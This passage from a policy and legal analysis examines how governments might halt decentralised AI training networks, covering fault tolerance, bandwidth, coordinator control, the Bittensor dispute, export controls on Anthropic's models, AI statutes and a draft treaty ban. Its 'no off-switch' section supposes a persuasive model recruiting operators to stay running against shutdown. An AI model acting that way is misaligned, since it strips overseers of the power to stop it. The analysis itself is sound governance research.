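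The syncer, which holds the shared model, remains a weak point. If an authority shut it down, each learner could continue training alone, but their copies would drift apart and nothing would combine them. However, the syncer needs no AI chips, and the team ran it on ordinary processors chosen for their reliability, so it would be easy to set up again elsewhere from a checkpoint.

### Models split across nodes

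If each node in a network holds only part of the model, training stops when every copy of any one part is lost. Pluralis's Agora, for example, splits the model into seven stages and needs at least one working copy of each.

Random losses rarely stop a training network that keeps several copies of each stage of the model. If 70 nodes are split into seven stages, with ten copies of each, the chance that 30 random removals would eliminate every copy of some stage is about one in 1,900. But an authority that knew which machines held which stage could stop the run by removing all ten nodes in a single stage. Removing five of those ten would halve the network's speed, even with the other 65 nodes still running, because the slowest stage limits how fast text can move through the whole chain.

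The coordinator can reassign machines from well-supplied stages to the depleted one. Rahman cites an earlier system, SWARM, that does this when machines drop out. The reassigned machines need a copy of the missing stage, either from a surviving machine or from a checkpoint. If both are gone, the remaining six-sevenths of the model cannot work until the coordinator trains the missing part again.

Splitting the model therefore makes a run easier to break for someone with inside knowledge, and it makes checkpoint storage an especially valuable target.

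### Slower connections

Limiting bandwidth would in theory slow every node at once. An update to a model with 10 billion weights, at 8 bits each, is 80,000 megabits. Sending it takes 800 seconds at 100 megabits per second and 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours, at 10 megabits per second. If nodes trained for 38 minutes between exchanges, as INTELLECT-1's did, they would be waiting 26% of the time on the faster line and 78% on the slower one, counting only one-way transmission.

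The coordinator would respond, however, by having the nodes exchange updates less often. If they trained for ten times as many steps between exchanges, the waiting time would fall back to 26%, with some loss of model quality. Compressing the updates as heavily as Covenant-72B's software did would reduce the transmission time to under four minutes, even at 10 megabits per second. A tenfold cut in bandwidth would therefore hinder the training of a model this size but not stop it.

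Bandwidth matters much more for a larger run. In Rahman's simulation, a drop from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the hardware cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run about ninetyfold, to $2.79 billion. The network grows from 34 nodes to 3,082, and the nodes work in pairs because the cheapest design now uses a model too large for one node. Both networks do roughly the same amount of computing over the same two years, so each chip in the larger one does about a hundredth as much work and is idle for most of the run.

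Rahman rejects bandwidth caps. A node contains hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of hardware, so its operator can easily afford a better connection. Nodes could also sit among ordinary homes, and there are too many broadband customers to audit. To slow every node, a government would have to limit everyone to far below present speeds, which he considers politically unacceptable. Upload speeds already average 57 megabits per second in the United States and 47 in China.

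He adds that DiLoCo remains workable at lower speeds, with more compression and longer intervals. But by his own figures, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then cost ninety times as much, which few developers could pay. The difficulty of applying a cap is a better argument against it, but that difficulty arises mainly when nodes are hidden. When a network publishes its nodes' addresses, an internet provider could slow only those lines, and the operators would have to switch providers.

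### Coordinators, and the example of file sharing

The quickest way to stop a whole network at once is through its coordinator's servers. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of central control that most networks still have: algorithmic, where one server combines the updates, and operational, where an organisation assigns work and monitors the machines. Covenant-72B had the operational kind. Clark explains in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant AI's own software, Gauntlet, coordinated the participants through Bittensor. In a fully peer-to-peer design, the nodes would divide the work, check one another's results and admit newcomers themselves. No training network has reached that point, but file-sharing networks did, and their history gives some idea of what happens when central control disappears.

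Napster, which started in 1999, let people copy music directly from one another's computers, using an index on the company's servers to find who was offering each song. Record companies sued, and in 2001 a US appeals court held that Napster was probably liable, because it knew about the copying and could use the index to block it. The trial court then required Napster to keep every infringing song out of the index. Napster could not do this, and it switched off its service that July. Its users still had their music and their computers, but without the index they could not find one another's files.

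The companies behind two later programs, Grokster and Morpheus, kept no index of their own and left searching to their users' computers. In 2003 a trial court ruled in their favour, noting that sharing would continue with little interruption if both companies closed. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held instead that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes software with the aim of promoting that infringement. It found evidence of this aim in the companies' efforts to attract former Napster users. Grokster closed a few months later. The ruling gave courts power over the people who promoted the software, but it could not remove programs that people had already installed.

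LimeWire lost on similar grounds in 2010, when a federal court in New York ordered the company to disable the program's search and sharing functions. Within weeks an anonymous developer released a modified version that no longer depended on the company's servers.

BitTorrent is a set of rules for exchanging pieces of files. Anyone can write a program that follows them, so closing any one company would not end it. Early users needed a server, called a tracker, to find others with the same file, but from 2005 their programs could find one another directly. Copyright owners targeted the websites that listed files, the internet providers that could block those sites, and individual downloaders. In 2009 a Swedish court convicted four men connected with the best-known listing site, The Pirate Bay, but the site stayed online.

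With each change in design, the courts turned from a service that could stop everything to people who could stop only part of it. A training network could follow the same course, but it would be more fragile. Two BitTorrent users need each other for minutes and can use old home computers, while a large training run needs dozens of expensive servers to work together for months on one current version of a model, and someone to repair the software and deal with bad updates. An old file-sharing program may keep working for years after its developers leave, but an unfinished training run probably won't.

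### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

A dispute in April 2026 showed how much central control can remain in a network described as decentralised. The network, Bittensor, pays contributors to AI projects in tokens whose value depends on its own currency, TAO. Each project has its own subnet, which receives a share of newly issued tokens, known as emissions. On 9 April, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor.

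According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, the Const who later relaunched Subnet 3, of still controlling the network while claiming to no longer run it. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets, taken away the team's right to moderate its own community channels and unilaterally deprecated its subnet infrastructure. He also accused Steeves of putting economic pressure on the company by visibly selling large amounts of tokens during conflicts. Dare believed Steeves was punishing a project that had grown too big for him to manage.

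Steeves did not answer the allegations directly. According to The Block, he predicted that the episode would produce the first subnets that "run headless", and announced that ownership of a subnet would depend on how long a team committed its tokens. Other developers defended him. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* quotes Will Squires, co-founder of a company that runs three subnets, who said that Steeves had funded Covenant AI's training project, written its first payment rules and hired its first staff. Squires did not consider Dare the wronged party. TAO Daily, a news site sympathetic to Bittensor, argues that these developers had every commercial reason to stay neutral. But their own projects depended on Bittensor, so they also had reason to defend it.

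Each side accused the other of selling tokens to harm it. CryptoPotato's *Bittensor (TAO) Collapses 20% Daily* repeats a social media user's claim that Covenant AI sold 37,000 TAO, worth more than $10 million, as it left. TAO Daily later repeated the $10 million figure as fact. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a German report from the time, stresses that Dare's charges had not been independently confirmed.

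A very small group, called the Triumvirate, can change the Bittensor network's rules. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the group can change the software and carry out other privileged operations using three keys, all of which belong to the Opentensor Foundation. Token holders have no on-chain vote, and the developers have removed an earlier voting system. The documentation does not establish that Steeves controls the group, or that anyone used its power against Covenant AI.

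Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a planned replacement in which two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve each proposal. Up to 32 subnet owners and large token holders could then cancel the proposal by majority vote. If they did nothing, it would take effect automatically. The plan was still not in force in August 2026.

By ordering a few keyholders to stop payments, a regulator might cut the income of every operator on a subnet, in any country, without having to find any of their machines. The machines would keep training for hours or days, but operators who rent hardware must pay for it whether or not tokens arrive, so many would presumably leave within weeks. Control over the community channels would also help, because a coordinator uses them to recruit operators and announce software updates. Even public news of an order might do some damage. TAO fell 15%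 within two hours of Dare's announcement, which reduced the value of payments to operators throughout the network.

The same dispute gives reasons to doubt that the effect would last. The subnet had a new training scheme within four days, even though, according to TAO Daily, Dare still held its owner key and Steeves was telling people not to buy its token. The subnet recovered quickly partly because Steeves had written the original payment mechanism and knew how to replace it. Covenant AI said it would continue decentralised training elsewhere. Covenant-72B was already complete, so the dispute did not show how a run in progress would have been affected.

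Regulators' influence over Bittensor may also weaken as the network spreads power more widely. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* describes a plan under which people who lock up enough tokens could take over a subnet from its owner. A regulator that had persuaded one owner to cooperate might then find another in charge. The central keyholders still matter for now because they must switch the takeover system on.

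### The "no off-switch" argument

Critics of decentralised AI worry that nobody could turn a dangerous model off. Long, who works at Pluralis and favours such networks, made this argument early and in detail. He calls it the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of his own proposal.

In a data centre, Long writes, a few people can cut the power. In a decentralised network, the model keeps running for as long as the remaining machines can hold it, so nearly all the operators must withdraw at about the same time. They may not want to, because Long's proposed networks reward contributors with a share in the model. The more capable the model, the more an operator loses by leaving and the more a newcomer gains by joining. A model able to influence people might also recruit operators itself. Recruitment would require a much more persuasive and independent system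 than the rest of the argument does, but ordinary financial interest would be enough to keep many machines running.

One emergency measure Long discusses is to join the network and sabotage it with false updates. How well this works depends on how the network checks contributions. If it relies on deposits and spot checks, a government could accept the loss of its deposits and keep submitting bad work. If checking becomes easy and nearly perfect, sabotage fails, and Long thinks that physically disrupting communications might be the only option left. Defences against vandals would therefore also remove one of the few ways for outsiders to interrupt training. One method he reviews already provides a partial defence in theory, since it provably tolerates up to about 9% hostile nodes, though not when the model is split between machines.

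Long nevertheless concludes that decentralisation would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. A few companies and countries now control the leading models, whereas in his scheme many contributors would share ownership and smaller countries could take part. Developers would have less reason to race because they could achieve more by pooling their chips. The training data and methods would be public, so users could look for deliberate tampering. He also expects the full weights to remain impossible to extract, so no one could copy the model and remove its safeguards.

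Much of this depends on networks that do not yet exist. Companies will keep racing unless the pooled network can outperform them, and today's decentralised runs are far from doing so. Long is optimistic about scale because of Bitcoin, whose machines he estimates used 17 gigawatts in 2022, but mining differs from training. Public training data would help researchers inspect a model, but they still would not know everything the model had learned from it. Shared ownership does not guarantee shared control, as Bittensor's three keys show.

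The claim that a model's weights cannot be extracted from the network matters most for shutting the model down. If the claim were true, the model would exist only inside the network, and removing every copy of one stage would disable it everywhere. No existing network meets that condition, not even Pluralis's, which kept its checkpoints in cloud storage.

Kryś and colleagues take the loss of an off-switch seriously, but they distinguish published weights from a network that cannot be stopped. Anyone can download an open model, but running it for large numbers of users takes specialised chips, usually in large data centres that most people cannot afford. Governments can still intervene at those data centres. A peer-to-peer network that also ran the finished model could remove that option. Most known networks currently have a coordinator that a government could approach, so the loss of an off-switch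 is more a future possibility than a feature of the training runs completed so far.

### Once the weights are public

Interrupting a training network would not delete the copies of the weights that other people already hold, even if governments shut down the coordinator's servers, ended payments and arrested the developers. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network's supporters pointed out that anyone could still use Covenant-72B under its open licence, TAO Daily reported.

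Public checkpoints also let another group continue an unfinished run, and a later interruption leaves that group less work to do. If the authorities stopped the 100-day example on day 40, after its coordinator had published a checkpoint, a group with 70 similar nodes could finish the model in 86 days, compared with 143 days if it started from nothing.

Stopping the network would still prevent its machines from improving the model further, and a successor would need to find its own chips, operators and money.

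## What a government can do about an open, lawful network

If training breaks no law, the police have no offence to investigate, judges cannot issue search warrants, and prosecutors cannot have operators arrested or ask a court to forfeit their machines. An open network may publish its code, its progress and even a list of contributors without revealing any evidence of an offence. The government then has to use powers that do not require one. Legislatures created most of these powers for other purposes, such as controlling trade or preparing for war, and nearly all of them require the government to name a recipient.

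### Powers that need no offence

The table describes US law, since the United States has recently used one of these powers against an AI company.

| Power | What the government must show | Who receives the order | Speed | Review by a court | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information demand | The records are relevant to something the agency may look into | Anyone it can identify | Weeks | Before a court enforces it | None directly |
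| Licence condition | The activity already needs a licence, and the condition serves that law's purpose | The licence holder | Weeks or months | Usually after notice and a chance to comply | Can close a licensed site |
| Export control | The item falls under the export rules and poses a risk abroad | The exporter named in the letter | Hours | Very limited | Can stop exchanges with foreigners |
| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency with a substantial foreign source, and a foreign interest in the property | The sanctioned party and everyone who deals with it | Hours or days | Afterwards, with deference to the government | Can cut off payments and services |
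| Requisition | A statute that authorises the taking | The owner | Days or weeks | Afterwards, often about the price | Removes the machines taken |
| Civil injunction | A legal wrong or a public nuisance, and serious harm | Named defendants and those acting with them | Days if urgent | A judge decides from the start | Can stop a whole run |
| Voluntary agreement | Nothing | Whoever signs | Days or months | Only if someone challenges the agreement | Lasts as long as the signatories comply |

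An information demand is the mildest of these powers and the easiest to justify. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to demand records without evidence of wrongdoing, as long as the inquiry is within their authority, the demand is specific enough and the information is reasonably relevant. The Federal Trade Commission used a similar power in January 2024 to question Anthropic, OpenAI and three large investors about their partnerships. The executive order that made developers report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law under which wilful refusal to answer was a crime. The coordinator of a lawful run could therefore commit an offence by wilfully withholding records demanded under such a law.

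Covenant AI knew its participants only by their blockchain identifiers, so even a complete answer to a government demand for information might have contained no names. Cloud companies that rented out the machines would know more about their customers.

Licence conditions are of little use because no US agency licenses training runs. A large data centre may need air-quality permits for its backup generators, but a site with 16 H100 chips probably won't. Even where a permit exists, the regulator that issued it has no authority over what the chips compute.

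An injunction could be more effective, if the government had grounds for one. Courts do not stop lawful activity merely because officials consider it dangerous. Public nuisance comes closest to an exception, because it can apply to a lawful business that unreasonably interferes with a right everyone shares, for example by polluting a river. An attorney general would have to persuade a judge that training a model interferes with such a right even before anyone uses the model, which would be a new application of the doctrine. Copyright infringement is a more familiar ground, but the claim would belong to the copyright holders, and a network that had infringed would no longer be wholly lawful.

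Under the federal rules of procedure, an injunction binds the defendant's agents and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with the defendant. An order against a coordinator could therefore bind operators the court had never identified, once they received notice of it through the network's chat channels. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day.

### Taking machines and paying for them

Requisition means the state takes property for public use and pays for it. The Supreme Court held in 1952 that the president cannot do this on his own authority, and returned the country's steel mills, seized during the Korean War, to their owners. The power to requisition equipment under the Defense Production Act lapsed in 1953. A separate law still lets the president close or take over wire communications, with compensation, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war.

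Compensation normally covers the market price of the property but not the profits its owner hoped to make. At Rahman's prices, the hardware for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $31 million. That is a small sum for a national government, so the missing statute is a bigger obstacle than the money.

A government may not have to compensate operators if it only orders them to stop training. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful work. The owners claimed compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court refused it because the government had never taken possession of the mines. In 1951 the Court had upheld payment to the owner of a coal mine that the government had taken over. Operators told to stop training could still sell their chips or use them for something else, which would weaken their claim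 further. However, the wartime board acted under a statute, and no current statute clearly authorises a similar order against AI training.

### Asking for a voluntary halt

A government can also ask the coordinator to stop. A coordinator can pause its own run without anyone's permission, but developers who agree to pause together may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. OpenAI raised this question with Congress in September 2026.

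A safety motive does not reliably protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Developers can legally lobby together for a law that would make them all stop. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether the provision could cover an agreement to produce less, because its usual purpose is to increase supply.

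A voluntary halt binds only those who accept it. Even if Covenant AI had agreed to stop, Steeves could still have relaunched the subnet, as he did within four days of the company leaving.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly export controls can take effect against a single company. On 12 June, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required the company, effective immediately, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

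The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, after the models had been offline for 18 days.

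Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would require (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department regularly sends these letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The department had never before sent one that covered all foreigners worldwide.

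Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under the act lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

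The facts behind the order are disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that this bypass revealed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

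The legal basis was also weak in places. A person who uses a model over the internet receives its replies but not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to describe as a "release" of technology, the term in the regulation on exports to foreigners inside the country. The department could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its replies. But the same regulation exempts compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the original code from it. Three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, had also treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export.

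In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties also asked whether the department had skipped a consultation that the act requires for emerging technologies, and whether unrestricted models had the same capabilities. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Such a case is difficult to bring because Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review. The claims that remain are mainly that an official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

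The order took effect quickly largely because Anthropic obeyed it despite disagreeing with it. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the company also accepted continuing duties to have the controls lifted: looking for security risks, reporting malicious activity and working with the government on future releases. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without a public order.

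### Sending such an order to a network

The June order restricted access to finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones. An export control applied to a training network could interrupt the training itself. If a run based on DiLoCo has a node abroad or a foreign operator, the coordinator sends the model's weights to a foreigner in every round. According to both Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay, weights are a much clearer case of controlled technology than remote access is.

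Openness may provide a defence, however, because the export regulations exempt published software and technology. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both had public checkpoints. A coordinator that publishes every new version of the weights could argue that its exchanges contain only what anyone can download. The argument is weaker for updates the nodes have not yet published, and weaker still for a network like Pluralis's, which is meant to keep the full weights private.

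The department also needs someone to send the letter to. If a US company admits the nodes and combines their updates, the department can write to that company much as it wrote to Anthropic. A coordinator that knows its operators only by online handles cannot tell which of them are foreign, so it would probably have to suspend everyone. If it knew who was foreign, it could continue with American operators alone. Losing half the nodes would only double the remaining training time.

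Where no such company exists, the department would have to write to each operator, including any who never had to give a name, as was the case for Covenant-72B's participants. It could instead publish a rule that applies to everybody. Mayer Brown mentions an existing category in the export regulations that could be used for such a rule, though the department would first have to define which models it covers. An order to the three keyholders who control Bittensor's software would be quicker, but export law is poorly suited to them because they distribute payments and do not send weights to anyone.

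Emergency economic powers are better suited to blocking payments. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. This could cover a token payment to a foreign operator, but probably not a network made up only of Americans. The act protects "informational materials", and the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that a company could claim this protection for a model and its output. The claim seems at least as strong for published weights.

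### Federal review of new models

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary review of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of a model's development or release. It also leaves agencies' existing powers intact, including the export controls that Lutnick used soon afterwards.

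Officials presented the finished framework to leading companies at the White House on 4 August, and those present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration has not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that even the range of models it covers was still unclear in October.

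Reports of the meeting suggest that the review would miss today's decentralised networks. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* summarises US media reports of a review that covers only "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* likewise reports that models anyone can download would be exempt. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B would both have been exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that any developer could decline to take part, so a network that kept its weights private could too. The review also comes shortly before release, when most of the training is over.

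The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would go further. According to CyberScoop, the bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency require frontier laboratories to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. A coordinator could build such a switch into its software, but operators who control their own machines could remove it.

### What the AI statutes require of a network

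The main AI statutes in Europe and the United States regulate developers more directly, but none gives an authority a general power to stop a training run.

| Law | Models covered | Who has the duties | How far it reaches training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | The provider that places the model on the EU market | Notice to the Commission may fall due before or during training |
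| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Whoever trained the model or started its training, with most duties limited to large developers | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers | Published safety plans and incident reports |

Under the EU AI Act, the provider is a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator, although it may be the consortium itself. Prime Intellect and Covenant AI would easily count as providers because they announced their models under their own names, while an operator who only lends a machine would not. If an anonymous group released a model without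 a company behind it, the Commission would have to show that the group was a "body" and find someone to hold responsible.

The guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. INTELLECT-1 falls below that figure and Covenant-72B above it. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information about its design and use, are exempt from most of the documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training text. The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

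Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so even a coordinator with almost no revenue could face a large fine. But the act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. During training, a provider's clearest duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a run has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could then ask questions months before release, but it could not use the act to stop the run merely because of its size.

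A relay like Teutonic's would be harder to classify. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model usually becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Each of the contest's 203 successive winners might have stayed below this limit, although together they produced a much better model.

California's definition suits networks better in one respect, because SB 53 covers a person who "initiated" a model's training, so a coordinator could be responsible without owning any chips. However, the law applies only above a threshold of about 200 times the computation used for Covenant-72B. A developer above it must publish a report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The requirement for detailed safety plans and the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to developers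 with annual revenue above $500 million, far more than the companies behind today's networks are likely to earn. New York's act uses the same computation and revenue thresholds, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

### Sanctions on code without an owner

A well-funded network could cross these thresholds with no company in charge. Two US disputes over cryptocurrency services show how courts treat that situation, although neither concerned AI.

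Tornado Cash is software on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily see who paid whom. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. The sanctions covered the addresses of its smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on the blockchain. In 2020 the developers had given up their ability to change or remove some of these programs.

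In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the sanctions on these unchangeable programs were unlawful. The emergency powers act covers property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody could own programs that nobody could control or keep others from using. It said that closing any gap in the law was up to Congress. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

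Prosecutors had meanwhile charged one of the developers, Roman Storm, over the business he and his partners ran around the software, including the website many customers used to access it. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Soon after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the other two charges.

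The *Van Loon* ruling would give a training network only limited protection, because the network's chips, servers and bank accounts all have owners. Bittensor's software also does not fit the court's description, because three keys are enough to change it. The ruling would matter most for a payment program that nobody could alter, and perhaps for weights that anyone can copy. Storm's conviction depended on a licensing law that already applied to his business, so it does not help a government stop lawful training. But it suggests that if training above some size required a licence, courts could punish the people who ran the service even if nobody owned the code.

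### Suing a group without a leader

The defendant in the second case, *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members make decisions by voting with tokens. The founders of a cryptocurrency trading platform transferred control of it to the DAO in 2021, partly because they believed regulators would then find nobody to sue. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, sued the DAO itself for offering trades without the required registration.

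The regulator delivered the lawsuit through the help-chat box on the group's website and announced it in the group's online forum. A federal judge in California accepted this, but also had the regulator serve the two founders, who still held tokens. He found that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, which in California requires little more than a common purpose, a common name and circumstances that make it fair to treat the group as a single entity. The group never appeared in court, and in June 2023 the judge fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website closed.

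Participants in a training network also work under a common name towards a common result, so a court could plausibly treat them as an association. But the CFTC counted as members only people who had voted with their tokens. Bittensor's ordinary token holders have no on-chain vote, and operators who only supply computation may be closer to contractors. Nobody defended the group, so the ruling left the best arguments against it largely untested.

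The regulator that sued Ooki DAO served the lawsuit through the group's own chat box. A regulator could send an information demand or an injunction to an open network in the same way and argue that its operators had received notice. It would still need a legal basis for the demand. Ooki DAO lost because it had not registered as trading law required, and an open, lawful network has no such duty.

### Objections to halting lawful training

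Some critics think governments should leave these networks alone even if they find the powers to stop them, partly because existing networks add little risk. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging the networks by marginal risk, the danger they add to what people can already do. They write that intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised models stay well behind the leading ones and defences improve. Stopping Covenant-72B would have taken almost no capability away from anyone, because it performs about as well as a model from 2023 and Chinese developers now give away models that The Straits Times describes as rivals to the best American systems.

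This is a good argument for not halting the present networks, but it would no longer hold if governments stopped the largest commercial runs. A lawful network could then become one of the few places where models were still improving, and its marginal risk would be much higher. A government can prepare for that by asking coordinators for information now, which would be little trouble for anyone.

A second objection is that shutting out independent developers would leave advanced AI to a few companies and states. Kryś and colleagues think collectively owned models could protect against economic and political disempowerment. They add that decentralised training could draw on private data, such as conversations or CCTV recordings, without the owners handing it to a central entity. The June order strengthens the objection, because Lutnick singled out one company without publishing any standard.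 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers". Anthropic's Dario Amodei had himself called for a power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism.

Clear rules and proper judicial review would answer much of that complaint. They would not spread control over AI more widely, but existing networks do not do that very well either, because joining Covenant-72B is expensive and only a few people can change Bittensor's rules.

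Freedom of speech is a legal objection as well as a moral one. US appeals courts have held since the late 1990s that computer code can be protected speech, so an order against publishing software or weights would face a serious constitutional challenge. An order against running chips would be easier to defend. Courts usually allow limits on conduct that incidentally restrict expression if the limits serve an important purpose unrelated to the message and go no further than necessary. An order to stop all training above a certain size would therefore have a better chance than one that targeted open models because they are open. In Montana, a 2025 law also requires state and local authorities to show a compelling reason for restricting the lawful use of computing resources.

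Operators also have a property claim. They bought their machines for a purpose that was legal at the time, and a shutdown would take away income even though they had done nothing wrong. The gold-mine ruling suggests that courts might award them nothing, but a legislature could still choose to compensate them. Compensation would be cheap for a network of the size Rahman prices at $31 million, and the offer might persuade anonymous operators to identify themselves. It could also attract new operators who joined in order to be paid for leaving, so a sensible scheme would cover only hardware that was in the network before the government announced the scheme.

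## Writing a prohibition that covers distributed training

If a legislature makes a training run illegal, police have an offence to investigate and courts can authorise searches. But to cover a run with many owners and no single site, the law must define the forbidden act, the size at which the ban applies, how to add up the work of different operators, and what each participant has to know before a court can punish them.

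No country has passed such a ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full ban as a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Rahman does, and want to stop anyone from building AI that is far better than people at every mental task. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign. The treaty would bind states, each of which would then have to write its own criminal law.

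### The forbidden act and the size of the run

The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's weights, from initial training on raw text to later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition does not depend on where the machines are or who owns them, so it covers a run spread over 70 operators as fully as one in a single data centre.

| Operations in the run | Rule in the draft |
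|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore use training computation as a proxy and set the limit slightly below the amount used for strong models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

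A developer might try to lower its operation count by training with less precise numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the developer could argue that each 8-bit operation should count as half. The draft prevents this by counting either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The rules for the middle band are harder on decentralised runs than the table suggests. The coordinator would have to submit all the training code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors, "physically present at the training facility", would then have to approve the run in writing. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both fall in this band, but neither was trained at a single facility that inspectors could visit. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, and another article restricts research into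 decentralised methods that could allow dangerous training outside monitored sites.

Unless the coalition created a special procedure, a decentralised run above 10²² FLOP could probably never get approval. The effective limit for decentralised training would then be a hundred times lower than the headline figure. A national law would be clearer if it banned any run above 10²² FLOP outside a registered facility. That offence would also be easier to prove, because prosecutors would have to show much less computation.

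### Adding up the work of many operators

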